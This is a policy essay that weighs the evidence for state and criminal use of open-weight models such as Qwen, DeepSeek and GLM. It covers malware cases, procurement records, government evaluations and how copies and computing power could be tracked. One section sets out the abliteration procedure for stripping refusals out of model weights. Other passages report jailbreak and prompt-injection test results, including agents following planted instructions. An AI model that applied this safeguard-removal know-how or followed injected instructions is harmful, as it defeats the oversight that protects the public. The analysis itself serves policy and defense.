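Some official claims rest on evidence that the public cannot examine. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu AI's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals interception and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

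If the visits took place, they are poor evidence of acquisition, because anyone can get GLM-5.2 for free from two hubs without visiting Zhipu AI. The visitors could have wanted technical help, a model that the company had not released, or something else. The committees' report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

A US State Department spokesperson went further in October 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The claim is about the company's conduct. It would cover advice from DeepSeek's engineers, for example, but not a PLA unit downloading R1 without the company's knowledge. Because the statement doesn't specify what the support was, the claim can't be placed at any of the five stages.

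### LAMEHUG

The clearest evidence of an open model's use in an operation comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, reported malware it called LAMEHUG. Attackers posing as a ministry official had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware collected system information and copied documents from the victim's computer. Unlike ordinary malware, it used a language model to write some of its commands.

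CERT-UA, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), identified the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, which the LAMEHUG malware reached through Hugging Face's online service. The attackers therefore accessed the model through a service and used it in an operation, but there is no evidence that they possessed the weights. They may have had their own copy, but they didn't need one because the weights stayed on the host's side. This arrangement was practical because a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too large to email.

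Attribution to Russia is less certain than the technical finding. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, links the attack "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not publish its reasoning. As of April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, attributed the malware to APT28 without giving a confidence level. The entry also lists a second name, PROMPTSTEAL, for related software, so someone compiling cases from different companies' reports could easily count the malware twice.

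Qwen's Chinese origin was irrelevant to who was behind the attack, as the origin of any model available worldwide would be. An analyst who saw only the model's name might have wrongly suspected China.

According to the House committees, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports described the attacker's tool as a Chinese open-source security-testing program powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that the model was used in a real attack, but anyone can download the program, so the attacker could as easily have been a criminal gang as an intelligence service. The case counts as state use only if someone establishes that a state was behind it.

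Companies that host models sometimes catch state hackers using them. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models themselves. The argument is correct, although OpenAI benefits from it because it sells access to closed models. Threat reports from companies such as Microsoft and Google will therefore mostly cover hackers who used a model through a service. If APT28 had used a private copy of Qwen to write the commands beforehand, CERT-UA would probably have found ordinary-looking malware and had no reason to mention a language model.

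### Use that developers allow

Llama's terms originally barred all military use, including by the US armed forces. Shortly after the reports about ChatBIT, Xataka On reported, Meta changed the terms to allow use by American national-security agencies, and later by those of allied countries. A Chinese military laboratory would now breach Meta's terms by running the same files that an American one is allowed to use.

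Permission to use a model is not evidence that an agency has reached any of the five stages. An agency that Meta has approved may never have downloaded Llama, and another may have been testing it privately long before Meta allowed it. Public permission makes it easier for agencies and contractors to talk about their work, since they no longer have to admit to breaking a licence.

The PLA's move towards Chinese models has had a similar effect. DeepSeek published R1 under the same MIT licence as GLM-5.2, so a PLA unit is free to run it. ChatBIT was built on an unauthorised copy, but most of the models named in recent tenders could be authorised copies. In 2024 the NTIA was concerned that foreign armies would build on American weights. Two years later, most of the public evidence about the PLA concerns Chinese weights, although some of these, such as DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model, were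 derived from American models.

### Whose use becomes visible

| Case | Stages with evidence | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Possession, adaptation | Research paper | No sign of deployment |
| Norinco's ChatGLM design | Planned adaptation | Patent | May never have been built |
| PLA requests for DeepSeek and Qwen | Intended possession and deployment | Tenders, some awards | Delivery seldom recorded |
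| TRS's DeepSeek-based system | Deployment, perhaps only access | Seller's annual report | Seller gains from the claim |
| LAMEHUG | Access, use in an operation | Malware | Moderate confidence in the Russian link |
| South Korean banks | Use in an operation | Reports of the break-ins | No state established |
| Llama for US and allied agencies | None | Change in Meta's terms | Permission does not show use |

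Most entries in this table are from China, but that doesn't mean China uses open models more than other countries do. In an earlier study that found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese procurement records from 2020, CSET observed that the PLA prefers to keep its actual capabilities secret. The PLA still publishes what it wants to buy, probably because many of its suppliers are private firms that would not otherwise hear about the work. Its researchers also publish papers and apply for patents, as researchers elsewhere do.

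Russian use is known only because an attack reached Ukraine, which had capable investigators and a strong interest in naming the culprit. If a Russian service had used Qwen to sort stolen documents in Moscow, CERT-UA would not have noticed. Evidence about Western agencies comes mainly from the uses a developer permits. The procurement studies cover only China, so they give no comparable count for the United States or its allies. There is no evidence at all about countries that publish no tenders and have not been caught using open models.

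Suppose two armies each have 400 projects involving open models. The first publishes notices for one in ten of its projects, and the second for one in a thousand. Researchers who found every notice would have 40 from the first army and most likely none from the second. They would be wrong to conclude that the second army does not use open models.

The public record also covers research and procurement better than actual use. Researchers gain from publishing papers about adapting models, and buyers must describe a system before anyone can build it, but a unit with a working model has no similar reason to announce it. An absence of public evidence about Chinese operations with DeepSeek is therefore to be expected whether or not they are happening.

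None of the cases with a known origin was discovered through a download log. Reuters and Recorded Future worked from papers and patents, CSET and the Jamestown Foundation from tenders, and CERT-UA from malicious emails. OpenAI and Microsoft had logs, but these recorded what people asked a hosted model to do. Nobody outside the US government can check the basis for the State Department's claim or the report of visits to Zhipu AI. The ChatBIT researchers almost certainly had an unauthorised copy of Llama, which became known because they published a paper under their own names.

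## What copy counts can show about an ongoing threat

Reports on open models often give figures for their spread alongside a warning about national security, without explaining how the two are connected. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, calls Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". Its next sentence notes that at least seven Chinese developers release capable systems with open weights. Showing that wide availability creates a threat takes several more steps, and tracking copies helps with only some of them.

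### From copies to a threat

The full argument is that a model poses a continuing threat if five premises are true and stay true: many copies of the model exist, some of the holders are hostile, those holders can run it, they can remove its safeguards, and it gives them something they could not get otherwise.

| Premise | What tracking contributes | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies exist | Download counts, mirrors, derivatives, swarms | Signs that people have kept the files |
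| Some holders are hostile | Very little | Incident reports, intelligence, papers and tenders |
| They can run the model | Derivatives and server scans show that some holders can | Hardware requirements and rental prices |
| They can remove the safeguards | Listings of stripped versions | Refusal tests before and after |
| It gives them something new | Nothing | Capability tests against the alternatives open to them |

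A precise figure for one premise is worth little if another is a guess. Suppose that a model has 5,000 holders, that one in 1,000 is hostile, that 40% of the hostile ones can run it, and that it gives a quarter of those something new. If safeguards are no obstacle, the expected number of dangerous holders is

5,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

But nobody knows the hostile share. The answer would be 5 if the share were one in 100, and 0.005 if it were one in 100,000. Counting the copies more accurately would not narrow this thousandfold range. The later shares also have to describe hostile holders, not holders in general, because an intelligence service is much more likely than the average downloader to own a suitable server.

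Some holders are plainly not hostile. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Irregular also ran its own copy for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Download counts cannot distinguish these testers from attackers. Incident reports can show that an attacker used a model, as with LAMEHUG, but not how many other attackers have it.

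Derivatives are better evidence on the third premise, because people who fine-tune a model need hardware that can run it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen and infers that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Her argument is about industrial strength, and the count is weak evidence about misuse. Many of the derivatives probably come from small Qwen models, so the count also doesn't show that 100,000 people could run a model as large as GLM-5.2.

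### Marginal risk

The fifth premise concerns marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what people could already do. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* also considers marginal benefits, since defenders can use the same files. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as writing that, even with perfect forecasts of what models can do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

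Much of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare the model with. ExploitBench, a public test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, a form the public cannot get. An attacker who had them in that form would seem to gain nothing from GLM-5.2. But if the normal safeguards block such work completely, an outsider's score without GLM-5.2 is zero, and the model adds the full 21.4 points.

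An attacker who already has an open model gains less from the next one. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the American centre wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32% on the same test and GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. K3 therefore adds about eight points for somebody who has GLM-5.2. (GLM-5.2's own score differs by almost three points between the two reports, so small gaps mean little.)

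The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

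Each attempt at an attack of this kind could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use a billion. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price of $3.48 per million, a billion tokens would cost $3,480. Twenty hours of an expert's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost $3,000. This rough calculation suggests that an organisation with skilled hackers on staff would save little on a single attack. People who cannot find or trust such an expert would gain most, as would anyone who wants to attack hundreds of networks at once.

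A copy can last for decades, but it is an ongoing threat only while it gives attackers an advantage over defenders, which may not last as long. UK AISI found in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and it treats the gap as time for defenders to act. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Once software makers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer use an old copy of GLM to exploit it. But many machines go unpatched for years, and the copy stays useful against those.

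Researchers can measure marginal risk more directly by giving one group of people the model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have, then comparing how well the two groups do. The difference is called uplift. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI (now called CAISSI), has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### NTIA's plan to monitor open models

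In 2024, NTIA considered three policies for powerful open weights: restricting their release, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, under which the government would collect and evaluate evidence, then act if necessary. The possible actions NTIA listed included restricting access to models.

This plan fits the argument above because it treats spread as one kind of evidence among several, but the evidence may come too late. If monitoring shows in October that a model published in June is dangerous, restrictions can reach only people who have not yet downloaded it. The evidence would be more useful for deciding whether developers should publish the next model, but the agency admitted that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases.

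NTIA wrote that the government then lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It produced the report under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. CAISI, which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by reorganising its AI Safety Institute, has since taken on part of the work. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess the adoption of foreign AI systems. This is narrower than NTIA's plan, which would also have covered American open models.

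### What CAISI counted

CAISI's first large evaluation under this mandate, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, which some press coverage reported as "more than 1,000%". The announcement does not specify whether the figure refers to a monthly rate or a running total. A running total can rise this much even when monthly downloads are flat. If a developer's models had one million downloads by the end of January and 1.25 million in each of the next eight months, the running total would reach 11 million, a rise of 1,000%.

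The centre also measured use. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open model used for comparison. The announcement still lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind American developers, which can be consistent with that figure because use can grow quickly and still be small.

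CAISI's full report concludes from these figures that the "expanding use of these models may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, as quoted in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The inference is reasonable for developers and consumers. CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read, and agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. Every business that deploys such an agent is another possible victim, so growth in use increases the total risk, even if downloads measure that growth badly.

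The inference is weaker for attackers. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But the best American model also solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A model that agrees to help with an attack but does it badly adds less risk than one would expect from the 94% compliance rate alone. According to MeriTalk, CAISI cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

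In December 2025 CAISI used downloads to make the opposite point. It wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking "has not had wide adoption", because after a month the model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Size probably accounts for part of the gap with gpt-oss, since Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion weights and one version of gpt-oss is small enough to run on a good laptop.

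The 2026 evaluations concentrate on capability. CAISI's May evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Neither that evaluation nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes download figures. This change makes sense if the aim is to judge what an attacker could do, but it leaves the part of the mandate about adoption mostly unfulfilled.

These evaluations also address the premise about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. CAISI calls such results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it only varied its prompts and did not test versions with the safeguards removed from the weights.

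### The House chairs' report

The joint investigation that the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published in November 2026 is mostly about American businesses. It examined three of them, which the chairmen called "illustrative, not exhaustive":

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
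- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the figures for the first two companies came from the companies themselves. These figures are much better evidence of use than a download count. Sales figures would not have included this use, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. But three companies chosen as examples cannot show how common the practice is. As evidence of that, the chairmen cited the 41% of downloads that went to Chinese-made models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That figure is worldwide, so it cannot show how many American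 companies use the models.

The report discusses two different threats. One is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models that may behave badly or become expensive. The foreword compares this to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports a warning that removing the models would take years and cost billions. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

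The other threat is that attackers will use the models. The chairmen's main evidence is GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu AI released in August 2026. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open model so far. The foreword adds that it builds complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before, and that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap. GLM-5.3 scored on Epoch's index where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. The two estimates differ by only a month or two, and a gap of either length closes soon enough to matter.

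The evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards is less mixed. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They used simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's protected models. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite a separate estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusals from roughly 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%.

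The chairmen also observed that major American companies use some of the model families that appear in Chinese military tenders. This overlap establishes very little, because a copy of Qwen on a closed Chinese military network has no connection to Airbnb's copy, and neither makes the other more dangerous.

Several of the 12 recommendations would improve tracking. One is an "AI bill of materials", in which sellers would list the models inside a product. Buyers might want such a list because sellers don't always disclose this information. The public learned which model Cursor's Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it. The list would help measure the threat from dependence but not the threat from attackers, who have no reason to fill one in.

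### 6,500 models labelled as stripped

In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards. He traces abliteration to a 2024 paper by the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery determines whether it refuses. The basic procedure needs no further training:

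1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the numbers inside it as it reads them.
2. Subtract the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a list of numbers, or direction, that is associated with refusing.
3. Scale this direction to length one and call it r. Then replace each table of weights W that writes to the model's internal state with W − r rᵀ W.

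The altered tables can no longer write anything along that direction, so the model loses much of its ability to refuse.

The labels support the premise that people can remove safeguards, but a single working model with its safeguards removed would support it almost as well. With so many available, someone who could never remove the safeguards themselves can easily download a stripped version of nearly any popular model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone.

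Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, replies that a model stripped of them is just one that answers. People have ordinary reasons to want such a model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a general stripped model may not fit that description. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

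Both sides have a point, and the count cannot settle the disagreement because it measures supply. It doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, how many ran them, or what they asked. Even as a measure of supply, it is imperfect. If three people each upload the same stripped model at ten levels of quantisation, a search could find 30 models where there is only one. The label is also only the uploader's claim. One developer reports that an abliterated GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, based on the developer's own tests. A stripped model that keeps its original name would not be counted.

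The total also mixes small models with large ones. A stripped model that runs on a phone may comply with a request to write an exploit but fail every time. A capable stripped model is a more serious concern. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts to exploit known browser flaws and, in a separate set of tests, complied with every harmful request once they had removed its restrictions. A better count would include only stripped models above some tested level of ability, and the total would be far lower than 6,500.

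### Whether one copy is enough

Some people argue that the total number of copies is irrelevant because an attack needs only one copy in capable hands. An intelligence service that has downloaded GLM-5.3 once can put it on a thousand servers, and deleting half of the world's other copies would not affect the service's own. On this view, the important moment is the release. UK AISI likewise warns that publishing the weights permanently removes some options for limiting misuse.

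The argument is right about intelligence services and other skilled groups, which would probably get a copy whether the hub counted a thousand downloads or a million. It works less well for harms that ordinary people commit. Suppose each of 10,000 amateurs with a stripped model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

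With 100,000 amateurs, it rises to about 63%. For fraud or sexual images made without consent, the number of people with the tools probably affects the amount of harm even more directly.

The number of copies also matters when the concern is harm to users of insecure models, such as businesses whose agents might follow an attacker's instructions. Its relevance therefore depends on the harm in question, which official reports seldom specify. If the concern is espionage by a major power, a rise in downloads from half a million to a million should hardly change the assessment.

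### Whether low counts can reassure

Readers of CAISI's remark about Kimi K2 Thinking might conclude that an unpopular model is a safe one, and they would be partly right. Fewer people will build attack tools around a little-known model, fewer businesses will be exposed to its faults, and its last copies are more likely to disappear if the developer withdraws it.

The reassurance does not extend to skilled attackers. If 500 people hold a model and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of them is hostile is 39%. In practice it may be higher, because people planning an attack look for the most capable model, not the most popular. The largest models get few downloads because they need expensive hardware, so their holders are better equipped than most. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives about 94,000 downloads for the model eight days after its weights were released.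 That is fewer downloads per day than GLM-5.2 averaged in its first month, although GLM-5.3 is more dangerous.

A model with a low copy count can also have many users. Anysphere may have needed only one copy of Moonshot's model to build Composer 2, which then reached programmers who had never heard of Moonshot.

### Watching computing power instead of files

Nobody can recall released weights, so some proposals focus on the chips that run them. Unlike weights, chips have serial numbers, wear out, and cannot be copied. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints, and computing power is the obvious candidate.

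Running a large model takes powerful hardware. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200 chips and newer ones. The weights take up about 753 gigabytes and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require at least six chips. In practice, an operator would use a standard eight-chip server.

At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server would cost $768 a day. The $4,400 estimated for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would pay for less than six days. A government that wanted to stop a criminal gang from running the model would have to watch rentals this small, and thousands of hospitals, universities and start-ups rent just as much. The company that owns the chips can see who is paying and for how long, but normally not which model is running. It would therefore face many false alarms, as would an analyst looking for spies in a download log.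 The American chip rule of November 2026 is aimed at much larger customers than a gang renting one server.

Smaller models weaken the control further. Zhipu AI also released GLM-5.3-Flash, whose 321 billion weights take up about 161 gigabytes at four bits each. A few high-end desktop computers have that much memory.

Companies that host open models for others are in a better position because they can see both the customer and the requests. They could refuse to serve stripped versions and could report attacks in progress, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with state-linked hackers who used GPT-4. This would affect attackers without their own hardware, but it would also push the more careful ones towards private servers, where nobody else sees the requests.

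Limiting access to computing power is a better way to control the scale of attacks. Suppose one eight-chip server can run 20 attacking agents at once. A group that wanted 20,000 of them would need 8,000 chips, and a rental that large is hard to hide from the owner of a data centre. Chip controls could therefore keep a gang with a stolen credit card from attacking on the scale a state can, even though both have the same model file. The controls are much weaker against a major power, which has its own data centres and can choose which work gets the chips. Export controls may limit how much AI its armed forces and companies can run in total, but its intelligence service would need only a tiny share of that to keep one model running.
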